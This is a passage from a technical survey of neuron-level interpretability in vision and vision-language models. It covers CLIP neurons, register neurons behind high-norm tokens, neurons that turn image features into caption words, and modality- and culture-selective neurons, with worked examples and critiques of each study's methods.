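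In 2021, Goh and colleagues found neurons that respond to recognisable concepts just before the output of CLIP's ResNet. In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues found that the MLP layers, which contain the neurons of CLIP's vision transformer, have little direct effect on accuracy. The two models' architectures explain part of this difference.

The ResNet's last neurons are the only input to the pooling heads, so if their activations were the same for every image, the embedding would be too. In the transformer, by contrast, the 2023 decomposition counts a neuron's contribution through a later head as that head's direct effect.

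By the same definition, the ResNet's last neurons have no direct effect, because all their paths run through a pooling head. A decomposition by heads alone would make them look irrelevant too. Their contributions are comparable to the second-order effects of transformer neurons, a comparison Bu and Gandelsman also make. Measured by second-order effects, transformer neurons in late layers also matter a great deal.

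The architecture is only a partial explanation, because MLP neurons active on the class token have a direct path to the output and the design doesn't force their contribution to be nearly constant. The two studies also measured different things. Goh and colleagues mostly examined which images activate a neuron, while the 2023 study measured what each component adds to the output. A transformer neuron could respond to spiders in photographs, drawings and writing and still have almost no direct effect on the output.

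### Patch tokens with unusually long vectors

In 2024, Gandelsman and colleagues left the influence of neurons on attention weights for future work. Jiang and colleagues later found neurons that affect these weights while studying high-norm tokens, which are patch tokens whose vectors become unusually long inside a vision transformer.

These tokens are rare. *SinkPruner* (2026) reports that most patch tokens in DINOv2, an image model trained without text, have norms of up to about 100, and that 2.37% have norms above 150. According to Jiang and colleagues, high-norm tokens appear mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. They attract much of the class token's attention and contain information about the whole image but little about their own patch.

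*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, to the input during training. The high-norm patch tokens then disappeared in DINOv2, OpenCLIP and DeiT-III, a model trained on class labels, but this method requires retraining the model.

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause in models trained without registers. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, they recorded the longest patch vector after every attention layer and every MLP layer for 1,000 images. The unusually long vectors first appeared after the MLP of layer 6, and the class token began to attend strongly to single patches just afterward. In DINOv2's ViT-L/14, the same happened at layer 17. Fewer than 10 neurons in the OpenCLIP layer and fewer than 25 in the DINOv2 layer were consistently very active on the patch with the longest vector.

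The researchers then searched for such neurons automatically. For each neuron $n$ in layer $l$, they calculated its average activation on the high-norm tokens of $M$ images:

$$s_{l,n}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{1}{|O_m|}\sum_{i\in O_m}a_i^{l,n}(I_m)$$

Here $O_m$ is the set of high-norm tokens in image $I_m$. They selected the neurons with the highest averages, 10 in OpenCLIP and 45 in DINOv2, and called them register neurons. For OpenCLIP, they searched only the layers before the long vectors appear.

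The researchers then changed the activations to test whether the register neurons cause the long vectors, since a high average doesn't show this. For every register neuron, they copied its highest activation to a chosen patch and set its activation on all other tokens to zero. The chosen patch then developed a long vector and attracted the class token's attention, and the other patches no longer did. The researchers could also arrange the tokens with long vectors in the shape of a heart.

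Doing the same with randomly chosen neurons had little effect, even when their activations were as high as those of the register neurons, so the direction of a neuron's output weights must also matter. The register neurons examined in layer 5 of OpenCLIP had large output weights in the same few dimensions, while random neurons did not.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that attention layers and position information may also help create high-norm tokens. The experiment shows that changing the register neurons is enough to move these tokens, but it doesn't show what activates the neurons on a particular patch. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) lists as future work the related question of how changes in an image's texture reach these tokens through heads and MLP layers.

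### Moving the activations to an added token

High-norm tokens lose the information about their own patch, so it is better to have them outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added a token of zeros to the input, gave it each register neuron's highest activation, and set that neuron's activations on the image patches to 0. For example, a register neuron with activations of 0, 9, 0 and 8 on four patches gets 0 on all four and 9 on the added token. The researchers call this token a test-time register because it requires no training.

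The table compares the unedited models with versions that have a test-time register or trained registers. No version of OpenCLIP with trained registers was available.

| Model and test | Unedited | Test-time register | Trained registers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet | 71.3% | 71.3% | – |
| OpenCLIP, object outlines from attention (mean intersection over union) | 34.7% | 40.0% | – |
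| OpenCLIP, objects found without labels | 30.8% | 30.9% | – |
| DINOv2, dividing scenes into classes (mean intersection over union) | 48.2% | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| DINOv2, object outlines from attention (mean intersection over union) | 38.3% | 38.9% | 33.9% |
| DINOv2, objects found without labels | 32.2% | 53.8% | 56.2% |

The largest gain is in finding objects without labels in DINOv2. This test's method compares patch features with each other, so a few abnormal patches can distort the results. The OpenCLIP features used were already fairly clean. The gain in outlining objects with OpenCLIP is less clear, because the share of correctly classified pixels fell from 76.0% to 74.2%.

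The same neurons can remove what unwanted patches of an image contribute. Jiang and colleagues used software to find the largest piece of writing in pictures that carried misleading labels, then moved the high-norm tokens onto it. This reduced the success rate of typographic attacks on CLIP from 50.5% to 7.5% and required changing only about 0.02% of all neurons. Covering the writing with its average colour worked equally well (7.6%), so the method has no practical advantage over editing the picture.

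### Neurons that influence attention without supplying a concept

A head's attention weights come from a softmax over scores, one for each token. Suppose four tokens all have a score of 0, so each gets a weight of 25%. If a neuron raises the score of one token to 3, that token's weight rises to 87% and the others fall to about 4% each. The head then passes on about a sixth as much from the other three tokens as before, even if the fourth contributes nothing useful.

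A model may benefit from such a token because a head's attention weights must sum to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes modified softmax functions that let a head output exactly zero, which prevents unusually long vectors from forming.

OpenCLIP's accuracy depends heavily on the register neurons. When Jiang and colleagues set these neurons' activations to zero without adding a token, zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. In each attention head, a token's key determines how much attention it attracts, and its value is the information the head takes from it. Accuracy returned to 71.3% when they also gave each head a constant key and value, the averages of the test-time register's keys and values over 1,000 images.

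The constants are the same for every image, so OpenCLIP doesn't need image-specific information in the high-norm tokens to classify ImageNet photographs. The 15.7-point loss therefore shows that setting neurons to zero can mislead, since the model was missing only a constant.

However, high-norm tokens contain information about the image. In DINOv2, a linear classifier trained on one such token correctly classified 84.5% of ImageNet images, compared with 73.3% for a token from the centre of the image and 85.6% for the class token. The test with constants covered only classification with OpenCLIP, so DINOv2 may still use this information, and either model may use it in other tasks.

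Jiang and colleagues conclude that not all neurons have a role related to image features, and that comparing activations with image features could not reveal the role of register neurons. This is true of the neurons' function, but their activations still depend on the image, since high-norm tokens tend to appear in uniform areas. A tool such as CLIP-Dissect might therefore label a register neuron "sky" or "wall", which would not describe its effect on attention. Some register neurons may also supply a concept, which these experiments don't rule out.

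### Register neurons in other models

Jiang and colleagues also tested LLaVA-Llama-3-8B, a chat model whose image encoder is a CLIP ViT-L/14. They moved the activations of 100 of the encoder's roughly 100,000 neurons to an added token, which they did not pass on to the language model. The average score on eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2, and no single score changed by more than 0.8 points. In the published examples, the language model's attention had fallen partly on irrelevant background patches. This stopped after the change, which made the attention maps easier to read.

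The examples suggest that high-norm tokens from the image encoder also attract attention in the language model. Other studies disagree with each other about whether this happens. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) measured attention for 300 pairs of images and questions and found that tokens with a norm above 100 in the encoder received about seven times as much attention as the rest. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that the language model attends little to such tokens and mostly to others. *Mind the Spike* (2026) distinguishes tokens that already have high norms when they leave the encoder from tokens that acquire extreme values inside the language model. Both kinds may exist, but that alone doesn't explain why the first two papers report such different levels of attention to the encoder's high-norm tokens. Applying both papers' measurements to the same model would help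 explain the difference.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers*, applied test-time registers to SigLIP 2, another image encoder trained with text. They trained an image generator on its patch vectors and measured quality by FID, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better). A test-time register improved FID from 5.89 to 4.63. In a larger version of SigLIP 2, the high-norm tokens formed two separate groups, and moving the activations of the first set of neurons removed only one group, so a single search can miss some of the neurons responsible. The researchers had to search for register neurons again, which improved FID from 6.66 to 6.48.

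Wu and colleagues also tried leaving the longest vectors out of the generator's training loss. FID got slightly worse, rising from 5.89 to 6.06. They take this as a sign that the missing information about the patches causes the problem, not the extreme values. However, they left out only 0.1% of the tokens.

Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Registers as Global Priors for Tokenized Image Generation*, criticise the 2025 method for relying on model-dependent settings to choose layers and neurons. They instead compare how strongly each layer's weights amplify real token vectors with how strongly they amplify random vectors of the same length, and search near the layers with the highest ratio. Within those layers, they still select neurons by their average activation on high-norm tokens.

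Hong and colleagues also argue that test-time registers contain smooth, scene-level information such as lighting and layout. Their main analysis measures how smoothly values vary across the coordinates of a token's vector, which has no direct connection to smoothness in the image. A comparison with the pixels gave only a moderate correlation. Using the registers to guide an image generator improved FID slightly, from 20.5 to 20.1.

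*YARD* (2026) uses the registers' lack of local detail to reduce hallucinations in vision-language models. It gives the model register tokens as a degraded view of the image and contrasts the resulting predictions with those for the normal view.

A token can also attract attention without an unusually long vector. In CLIP's ResNet, Bu and Gandelsman found no such vectors among the tokens entering the pooling layer, but the class token always attended very strongly to the last image token. They set one neuron at a time to zero and found fewer than 18 that strongly affected this attention. Moving these neurons' activations improved their segmentation by only 0.36 points with 100 pairs per class. With more pairs, it made little difference or made the segmentation worse.

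In language models, extreme activations and strong attention to particular tokens usually occur together. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that this depends largely on where the model applies normalisation, and that changing that arrangement separated the two. Jiang and colleagues' search starts from tokens with long vectors, so it would miss neurons that redirect attention without producing such vectors.

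## 2023 to 2024: Neurons that turn images into words in language models

Unlike an image encoder, which only produces vectors, a captioning model has to produce words, often with a language model originally trained only on text. In 2023 and 2024, three teams searched such language models for the neurons that connect what a picture shows with the word the model writes.

### A language model trained without images

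Schwettmann and colleagues used a captioning model that connects two separately trained parts, the image encoder BEIT, trained on images, and GPT-J, trained on text. Both stayed frozen while a single linear layer between them was trained on pairs of images and captions. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the model's captions are about as good as those from a version that uses CLIP as the encoder. The researchers compare the set-up to a question William Molyneux put to John Locke in 1688, whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise by eye the objects they knew by touch.

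BEIT turns an image into 196 patch vectors of 1,024 numbers each. The linear layer maps each vector to 4,096 numbers, the length of GPT-J's word embeddings. GPT-J receives the resulting vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the text.

The linear layer might do the translation by turning a patch that shows a dog into something close to the embedding of "dog". To test this, the researchers took 1,000 COCO images and found the five vocabulary items closest to each projected patch. They then measured how well these words fitted the image (CLIPScore, which uses CLIP's similarities) and how much they resembled human captions (BERTScore):

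| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Words closest to random vectors | 19.22 | 0.329 |
| Words closest to projected patches | 19.17 | 0.329 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |
| Nouns from human captions | 27.89 | 0.447 |

The projected patches did no better than random vectors. For one patch of a snowboarding picture, the closest words were "heels", "merits", "flames", "platform" and "fledged". Schwettmann and colleagues concluded that the translation from image to words happens inside GPT-J. The projected vectors must still contain information about the image, because GPT-J has no other source for it. The test shows only that the linear layer doesn't place these vectors near the embeddings of words that describe the image.

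### A gradient score for each neuron

To find the neurons involved, the researchers let the model write a caption and took its first noun, $c$. For neuron $k$ and image patch $p$, they calculated

$$g_{k,c}=Z_p^k\,\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial Z_p^k}$$

Here $Z_p^k$ is the neuron's value on that patch before the non-linearity, and $y_c$ is the model's score for the noun. The gradient measures how much $y_c$ would rise if the neuron's value rose slightly. If the value is 2 and the gradient is 0.01, the neuron's score is 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, which is roughly how much $y_c$ would fall if the value dropped to zero.

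This score estimates the neuron's indirect effect. One backward pass through the network gives the scores of all neurons, whereas ablating GPT-J's 458,752 neurons one by one would take a forward pass for each. The researchers call the score a rough heuristic. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes, so the score can be far off when removing a neuron has a large effect.

Most of the top-scoring neurons were in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. The supplement lists the 20 highest scores for each of seven random images. The highest is only 0.0214, so none of these neurons contributes much on its own. In one list, 19 of the 20 scores come from the same patch, which suggests that later attention heads got most of the relevant information from that position.

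### The words a neuron promotes

Schwettmann and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weight vector by the unembedding matrix to find the ten vocabulary items that the neuron promotes most. Unit 9058 in layer 12 promotes "swimming", "swim", "fishes" and "water", and according to the project page, it is most active on images and regions that contain water.

Only half of the high-scoring neurons passed the researchers' filter for interpretability, which required at least seven of the ten items to be English words of three or more letters. Neuron 15864 in layer 9, which promotes "lihood", "Advertisements" and a fragment of computer code, did not pass. It appears in the lists for five of the seven random images, so any effect it has on the caption is probably not specific to one subject.

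For the neurons that passed the filter, the promoted words had a mean CLIPScore of 23.43, compared with 21.74 when the researchers paired images with neurons at random. GPT-J's captions scored 23.62, but this comparison favors the neurons, because the researchers took the highest score among each image's neurons, while the model wrote only one caption. They also took the highest score for the random pairings, so the 1.69-point gain over those is the fairer comparison.

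### Locating objects and removing neurons

The neurons' activations on the 196 patches form a 14-by-14 map. Schwettmann and colleagues enlarged the maps, kept only activations above the 95th percentile and compared the result with hand-drawn outlines of objects. In all 12 COCO categories they tested, the selected neurons outlined the object better than random neurons from the same layers. For eight published pictures, the intersection over union for the average map of the top neurons ranged from 0.13 to 0.68. The threshold may explain some of the low values. If it applies to each picture separately, the map covers only 5% of the picture, so even a perfectly placed map would score at most 0.20 for an object that fills a quarter of the picture.

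A neuron that outlines dogs well could still be active on many other things. The researchers therefore selected 20 neurons for each of ten ImageNet classes and measured their activations on new images from all ten. The neurons were most active on images from their own class.

They then ablated neurons in order of their scores. Ablating 6,400 of them, or 1.4% of the total, reduced the probability of the original noun by 80% on average, while ablating 6,400 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. These are some of the captions:

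| Neurons ablated | Two animals | A horse |
|---|---|---|
| None | a dog with a cat | a man and his horse |
| Top 50 | a dog and a cat | a man and his horse |
| Top 100 | a lion and a zebra | the soldiers on the road |
| Top 800 | a tiger and a tiger | the soldiers |
| Top 6,400 | a tiger | the soldiers |
| Random 6,400 | a dog with a cat | a man and his horse |

The selected neurons therefore matter for the caption. The results also show that the model spreads a concept across many neurons. Ablating 50 neurons was not enough to remove the horse, and the first caption still names an animal of the cat family after 6,400 neurons are ablated. However, random neurons are a weak comparison because many of them are probably almost inactive on the image. Ablating neurons with equally high activations but low scores would test the score itself better.

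### One neuron's contribution to a word

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer*, proposed a simpler score that requires no gradients. They applied it to LLaVA and to InstructBLIP, another model that answers questions about images. At the moment when the model is about to write word $t$, neuron $n$ in layer $l$ contributes

$$s_t^{l,n}=a^{l,n}\,(w^{l,n}\cdot u_t)$$

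to the word's score. Here $a$ is the neuron's activation on the last token of the text so far, $w$ is its output weight vector, and $u_t$ is the word's row in the unembedding matrix. Suppose the activation is 3 and the output weights are (2, −1, 0.5). The vector for "bird" is (0.4, 0.1, 0.2) and the vector for "cat" is (−0.1, 0.3, 0.4):

- For "bird", the dot product is 0.8 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.8, and the contribution is 3 × 0.8 = 2.4.
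- For "cat", the dot product is −0.2 − 0.3 + 0.2 = −0.3, and the contribution is 3 × (−0.3) = −0.9.

The neuron therefore moves "bird" 3.3 points ahead of "cat". The contribution is the neuron's direct effect, ignoring the final layer normalisation. Pan and colleagues do not include the direct effects of attention heads.

The score covers one vocabulary item at a time. If a noun consists of several pieces, Pan and colleagues use only the first, which may also begin many other words. In *Attribution and Application of Multiple Neurons in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues criticise this limit and the reliance on the model's vocabulary. They use fuzzy sets to describe how several neurons represent a concept together, with each neuron belonging to the concept to some degree.

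### Tests of sensitivity and specificity

When LLaVA described a snow-covered church, the three neurons with the highest scores promoted "church", "religious" and "Church". The neurons that Schwettmann and colleagues' method selected for the same picture promoted fragments such as "dex" and "igung", or words such as "bird" and "backwards". Across 1,000 images, Pan and colleagues compared the noun with the words its top ten neurons promote, again using BERTScore:

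| Neurons selected by | LLaVA | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 0.236 | 0.626 |
| Gradient score (Schwettmann and colleagues) | 0.652 | 0.339 |
| Contribution to the word (Pan and colleagues) | 0.794 | 0.726 |

This comparison is circular. The contribution score is high only if the neuron's output vector points towards the noun, so the selected neurons promote the noun and related words by construction. The gradient score doesn't require this, so it can select a neuron that affects the caption through later heads even if multiplying the neuron's output vector directly by the unembedding matrix gives meaningless fragments.

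The specificity test has the same problem. Pan and colleagues defined a neuron's related words as the ones it promotes most, so a large difference between related and random words was inevitable. In LLaVA, each picture's top neuron contributed an average of 2.333 to ten related words and 0.014 to ten random words.

Two other results are more informative. Pan and colleagues took five pictures with the same noun and listed the top 100 neurons for each. More than 20% of the neurons were on all five lists in LLaVA, and mostly more than 40% in InstructBLIP. With the gradient score, the shares were mostly below 10% in LLaVA and below 30% in InstructBLIP. Some overlap is again expected because Pan and colleagues' score includes the noun's vector, but the neurons also had to be active each time. In LLaVA, the selected neurons were also most active on the image patches that show the noun. The score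 does not guarantee this, because it uses only activations on the last token.

### Replacing one concept with another

Pan and colleagues first tested the neurons' influence by adding random noise to the output weights of the top five neurons for a noun. LLaVA had described a picture as "a tree with many branches and leaves, set against a blue sky". After the researchers added noise to the neurons for "sky", the model wrote a fluent description that didn't mention the sky. Noise in the neurons for "branches" made it produce a meaningless string of syllables. Noise in five random neurons did not change the description.

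The nonsense may simply be due to the size of the noise. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the vector's 4,096 coordinates, which gives it a length of about 32, and this is multiplied by the neuron's activation. Noise in a very active neuron therefore adds a large random vector to the residual stream, while noise in an inactive neuron has no effect. Random neurons with similar activations would have been a fairer control.

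The targeted edit is more precise. To replace word $t_0$ with word $t_1$, the researchers add a vector $\Delta w$ to each selected neuron's output weights and use gradient descent to lower

$$a\,\big((w+\Delta w)\cdot u_{t_0}-(w+\Delta w)\cdot u_{t_1}\big)+\beta\,\|\Delta w\|_2$$

The first part is the neuron's contribution to the old word minus its contribution to the new one. The second part penalises large changes to the weights, which might affect other words. For an active neuron, gradient descent moves the weights towards the new word's vector and away from the old one's. In the example above, "cat" minus "bird" is (−0.5, 0.2, 0.2). Adding five times this vector changes the output weights to (−0.5, 0, 1.5). With the same activation of 3, the neuron now contributes 0.3 to "bird" and 1.95 to "cat".

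In this formula, the gain and the penalty both grow in proportion to the length of $\Delta w$. If a small change lowers the total, a larger one in the same direction lowers it further, so there is no best length. The learning rate and the number of steps determine how strong the edit is.

The edit worked in the published examples. LLaVA originally described "a white cat sleeping in a tree", and after different edits it described a white monkey sleeping in a tree, a white iPhone lying on a tree stump and "a white food in a tree". Pan and colleagues also edited "bird" into "cat" using one photograph, then tested the edited model on others. It described a second photograph of a bird as "a cat sitting in a puddle of water", and its caption for a waterfall stayed the same.

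These examples show that a few neurons can control which noun the model writes, but not that the edited model perceives a cat. It might still answer "yes" if asked whether the animal has feathers. The researchers also did not try the edit on text alone. If the edited model also wrote "cat" when a text-only question called for "bird", the neurons would be part of its general vocabulary and not specific to images.

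### Neurons for written words and generated pictures

In *Towards Neuron Attributions in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Fang, Bi and colleagues (2024) extended this approach to models that can also produce images. They studied GILL and a similar model, NExT-GPT. GILL connects a language model to CLIP for input and to the image generator Stable Diffusion for output. For each concept, they looked for one set of neurons important for writing the word and another important for drawing the object.

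A generated picture has no word score to attribute, so Fang and colleagues worked backwards from a region of the picture. If GILL draws a dog on a lawn, a segmentation model marks the dog. An existing attribution tool then estimates how much each coordinate of the language model's final vector matters for the marked region. The resulting list of weights replaces the word's vector in Pan and colleagues' formula.

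To allow for indirect effects, Fang and colleagues rescaled the contributions and raw activations to make them comparable, then gave each neuron the larger of its two values. This correction is crude because a neuron can be very active without any later component using its output. For written words, they also counted each neuron only for the word to which it contributes most, so a neuron that promotes both "horse" and "pony" would count for only one of them.

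The neurons important for producing words and those important for producing pictures were mainly in the middle and later layers, and the two sets overlapped only partly. For horses, the same neuron, number 5318 in layer 23, ranked first for both the word and the picture. For dogs, two different neurons in layer 24 ranked first. Fang and colleagues conclude that which neurons are critical depends on the modality, even for the same concept. However, they used different procedures for words and pictures, and two noisy rankings would overlap only partly even if the same neurons were important for both. The overlap between two rankings for the same kind of output would provide a baseline.

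Their method also performed only slightly better than simpler ones. The words from the neurons it selected had a BERTScore of 0.640 when compared with captions of the images, against 0.624 for raw activation and 0.618 for Pan and colleagues' score, with reported spreads of about 0.05. Raw activation had done far worse than Pan and colleagues' score in LLaVA, so its usefulness seems to vary between models or with the details of the test.

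Fang and colleagues also changed the output weights of the drawing neurons so that GILL would generate, for example, a cat instead of a dog. They measured how large a change this required, assuming that a smaller change means better-chosen neurons. The paper reports an advantage of nearly 15% over the best alternative, but the advantage in its three published examples is between 1.5% and 3.3%.

### Do these neurons translate images or amplify words?

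Schwettmann and colleagues describe the neurons they identified as converting visual representations into text. A neuron could also promote "horse" because earlier components have already added something like "horse" to the residual stream, in which case the neuron would only strengthen that existing signal.

Schwettmann and colleagues scored neurons on the image patches and found evidence of the conversion in early layers, while Pan and colleagues scored them on the last token, from which the model predicts the next word, and found evidence of it in late layers. These results may be compatible, since both kinds of neuron could help write the same caption, with attention heads in between carrying information from the patches to the last token.

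An early neuron's output on an image patch has no direct effect on the caption, because the model doesn't use that patch's final vector to choose the next word. The output has to pass through at least one attention head, which may change its direction. The words decoded from the neuron's output weights are therefore a guess at which words it promotes in the caption. An equivalent of the second-order effect in CLIP would show which words the neuron promotes after its output passes through the heads.

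The late neurons may well be amplifying an answer such as "church" that is already the highest-scoring word. According to research summarised in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025), middle layers in models like LLaVA pass the visual features relevant to the question to the matching words in the text, and later layers pass the combined result to the last token. One could check for amplification by decoding the residual stream just before the neuron's layer. If "church" already scores 8 and the next word 5, a neuron that adds 2 to "church" amplifies the existing answer, but if "church" scores 4 and another word 5, the same neuron changes the answer. None of the three studies reports such scores.

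At the image patches, neurons cannot be responding to words in the question or caption, because those words come later and image tokens cannot attend to them. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points this out for LLaVA, and the same is true of GPT-J. The neurons could still respond to a word-like signal that earlier layers have built from the image.

Later researchers found such signals with the logit lens, which multiplies a token's vector at any layer by the unembedding matrix. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) applied it to LLaVA-1.5. In late layers, the vector at each patch position yielded words for the object in that patch. These were often specific, such as a fragment of "gaze" rather than the expected "face". The number of objects sometimes appeared at background patches, though the paper suggests this may be an artefact of the language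 model's processing.

This result is not clear-cut. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) applied the logit lens to layers 26 to 28 of a vision-language model and found mostly commas, articles and prepositions. The image patches yielded words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" only after the researchers removed a component associated with text in general. According to *LatentLens* (2026), how far the vectors at image positions resemble language is still an open question. The logit lens also reads the whole residual stream, so it can show that a word has formed at a patch, but not which component wrote it there.

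GPT-J's weights were fixed before it received any image, so unit 2019 in layer 14, the horse neuron, learned to promote "horses" from text. Only the linear layer was trained on images and captions, and it must have learned to produce vectors that make existing neurons respond appropriately. These vectors need not resemble the embedding of "horse", because a neuron in layer 14 normally receives text that 13 earlier layers have already processed. The linear layer may therefore do part of the translation from image to word, in a form that a search for the words nearest to its output vectors would miss.

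Schwettmann and colleagues did not report testing whether the same neurons are active when GPT-J is given ordinary sentences about horses, though the experiment would be simple. The result would be harder to interpret in LLaVA, because its language model was also trained on images, which may have changed its neurons.

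## 2024 to 2026: Neurons selective for a modality, a culture or a task

The neurons that turn images into words each promote a few related words. Other researchers have looked for larger groups that serve a whole class of inputs, such as images, questions about one country, or tasks like reading the text in a photograph. Most of these studies follow the same procedure:

1. They give the model contrasting inputs, such as questions about different countries, and record the neurons' activations.
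2. They score how selective each neuron is for one kind of input.
3. They take the neurons with the highest scores, often 1% of the total.
4. They disable or amplify this group and compare the change in performance with the effect of doing the same to a random group.

The first three steps only find a correlation, so it takes the fourth to show whether the model uses the group.

### Scores for selectivity

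*MMNeuron*, a 2024 paper by Huo and colleagues, looked for neurons specific to a visual domain, such as medical images. It used an entropy score that other researchers had introduced to find neurons specific to one language in text-only models. Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, give the equations. Let $P_n^{(c)}$ be the share of tokens from domain $c$ on which neuron $n$ has a positive activation. Dividing by the sum over all domains gives the neuron's profile, and the score is the entropy of this profile:

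$$q_n^{(c)}=\frac{P_n^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'}P_n^{(c')}},\qquad H_n=-\sum_c q_n^{(c)}\log q_n^{(c)}$$

The entropy is low if the neuron's activity is concentrated in one domain. Take two neurons and three domains, with made-up percentages:

| Neuron | Everyday photographs | Medical scans | Documents | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 16% | 2% | 0.64 |
| B | 50% | 60% | 40% | 1.09 |

Neuron A's percentages add up to 20%, and dividing each by that sum gives a profile of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, its entropy is −(0.1 log 0.1 + 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.1 log 0.1) ≈ 0.64. Neuron B's profile is 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, and its entropy is close to the maximum for three domains, log 3 ≈ 1.10. The method selects neuron A because its entropy is lower.

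A neuron with values of 0.02%, 0.16% and 0.02% would also score 0.64, although it is hardly ever active. Zhao and colleagues therefore discard rarely active neurons first. Entropy also doesn't show which domain a neuron prefers. A neuron that is equally active on photographs and documents but never on scans scores 0.69, almost as low as neuron A.

Other scores can rank the same neurons differently. Neuron B ranks higher if the score is how often a neuron is active on medical scans (60% against 16%). It also ranks slightly higher if the score is the distance between that rate and the neuron's average over all domains (10 percentage points against 9.3). Neuron A ranks higher on the score Zhao and colleagues propose, which is the margin between a neuron's activation rate in its most active domain and its rate in the next one (14 points against 10).

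*MINER* (Huang et al., 2024) looked for neurons specific to a modality, such as images or text, rather than to a visual domain. *From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) represents this approach with a ranking of neurons by how often they are active. This simplified version does not compare different kinds of input, so it cannot distinguish a specialised neuron from one that is active on everything.

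### Visual, text and multimodal neurons in LLaVA

Xu and colleagues classified all 352,256 neurons in LLaVA-1.5's language model by the tokens that activate them. They used 23,000 photographs with detailed descriptions from the model's training data and kept the 50 image-text pairs that activated each neuron most. They rescaled activations so that each neuron's maximum was 10. A pair counted as visually active if the neuron's activation exceeded 2 on more than four image tokens, and as textually active if it exceeded 3 on more than two text tokens.

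The shares of the 50 pairs give the neuron's probabilities. If 30 pairs are active on image tokens only, 15 on both kinds and 5 on neither, the neuron is 60% visual, 30% multimodal and 10% "unknown". The table shows how many neurons had a probability above 80% for one type, in LLaVA-1.5 and in InternVL 2.5, another chat model:

| Type | LLaVA-1.5 | InternVL 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 5.4% | 8.6% |
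| Text | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% | 3.5% |
| Unknown | 5.7% | 12.8% |
| None above 80% | 69.2% | 69.5% |

More than two thirds of the neurons therefore have no clear type. Among the 10,000 clearest cases of each type, visual and text neurons were most common in early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in late layers. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model first processes images and text separately and later combines them.

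They did not report how the shares change with the activation thresholds, but they did vary the probability cutoff. With a cutoff of 90%, 3.2% of LLaVA's neurons are unknown, compared with 14.6% at 60%. The activation thresholds could matter as much. Suppose a neuron reaches 2.5 on ten image tokens and 2.9 on five words in every pair. It counts as visual, but if the threshold for image tokens applied to words too, it would count as multimodal. The rescaling also makes the result depend on a single extreme value, because a higher maximum lowers all of a neuron's other values. Xu and colleagues attribute InternVL's higher share of visual neurons and lower share of text neurons to its stronger training on images, but a different distribution of activations could also contribute.

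A neuron can be highly active on a word and still count as unknown if the word occurs only once or twice in a description, because the rule requires more than two text tokens. Xu and colleagues suggest that unknown neurons may be redundant. Yet removing the 14.6% with a probability of at least 60% lowered LLaVA's accuracy on questions about images from 65.6% to 58.9%. Removing the same number of random neurons lowered it to 54.3%, so the unknown neurons matter, but less than average. Xu and colleagues did not disable the visual, text or multimodal neurons, so these three labels describe activity, not function.

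They also had GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, describe neurons from five of their top pairs. In these images, patches were more visible the more they activated the neuron. This highlighting helped: for one neuron, GPT-4o's description changed from indoor settings to lamps. To test a description, a segmentation model marked the described objects in other images, and GPT-4o predicted the neuron's activation on each word. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations, averaged over 800 neurons of each type:

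| Neurons in LLaVA-1.5 | Described from top pairs | Described from random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 |
| Text | 0.240 | 0.149 |
| Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 |

These scores are low, since a correlation of 0.16 explains less than 3% of the variance. The published examples of visual neurons score between 0.31 and 0.66, much better than average. The marking may partly explain the low scores, because it treats the whole object as equally active when the neuron may respond to only a part of it. For visual neurons, descriptions from random pairs did almost as well as descriptions from top pairs. Scoring each neuron with another neuron's description would show how much of the 0.16 is specific to the neuron. All the test images also came from the neuron's 20 strongest pairs, so the test hardly penalises descriptions that are too general, a known problem from sanity checks of neuron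 descriptions.

### Culture-sensitive neurons

Zhao and colleagues looked for culture-selective neurons and tested what happens without them. They used CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about photographs from many countries. All questions were in English so that the researchers would not mistake language-selective neurons for culture-selective ones. They formed 25 groups, most defined by one country and language, and used half of the roughly 10,400 questions to select neurons and the other half to test them.

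For each group, they set the activations of 1% of the language model's neurons to zero. They then measured accuracy on questions about the same culture and about the other 24. The table gives the average change in percentage points:

| Model | Score used for selection | Same culture | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Margin | −5.5 | −0.6 |
| | Distance from average | −4.6 | −1.3 |
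| | Entropy | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Pangea-7B | Margin | −4.3 | −0.7 |
| | Distance from average | −4.2 | −1.3 |
| | Entropy | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Margin | −1.4 | −0.6 |
| | Distance from average | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| | Entropy | −4.4 | −4.4 |

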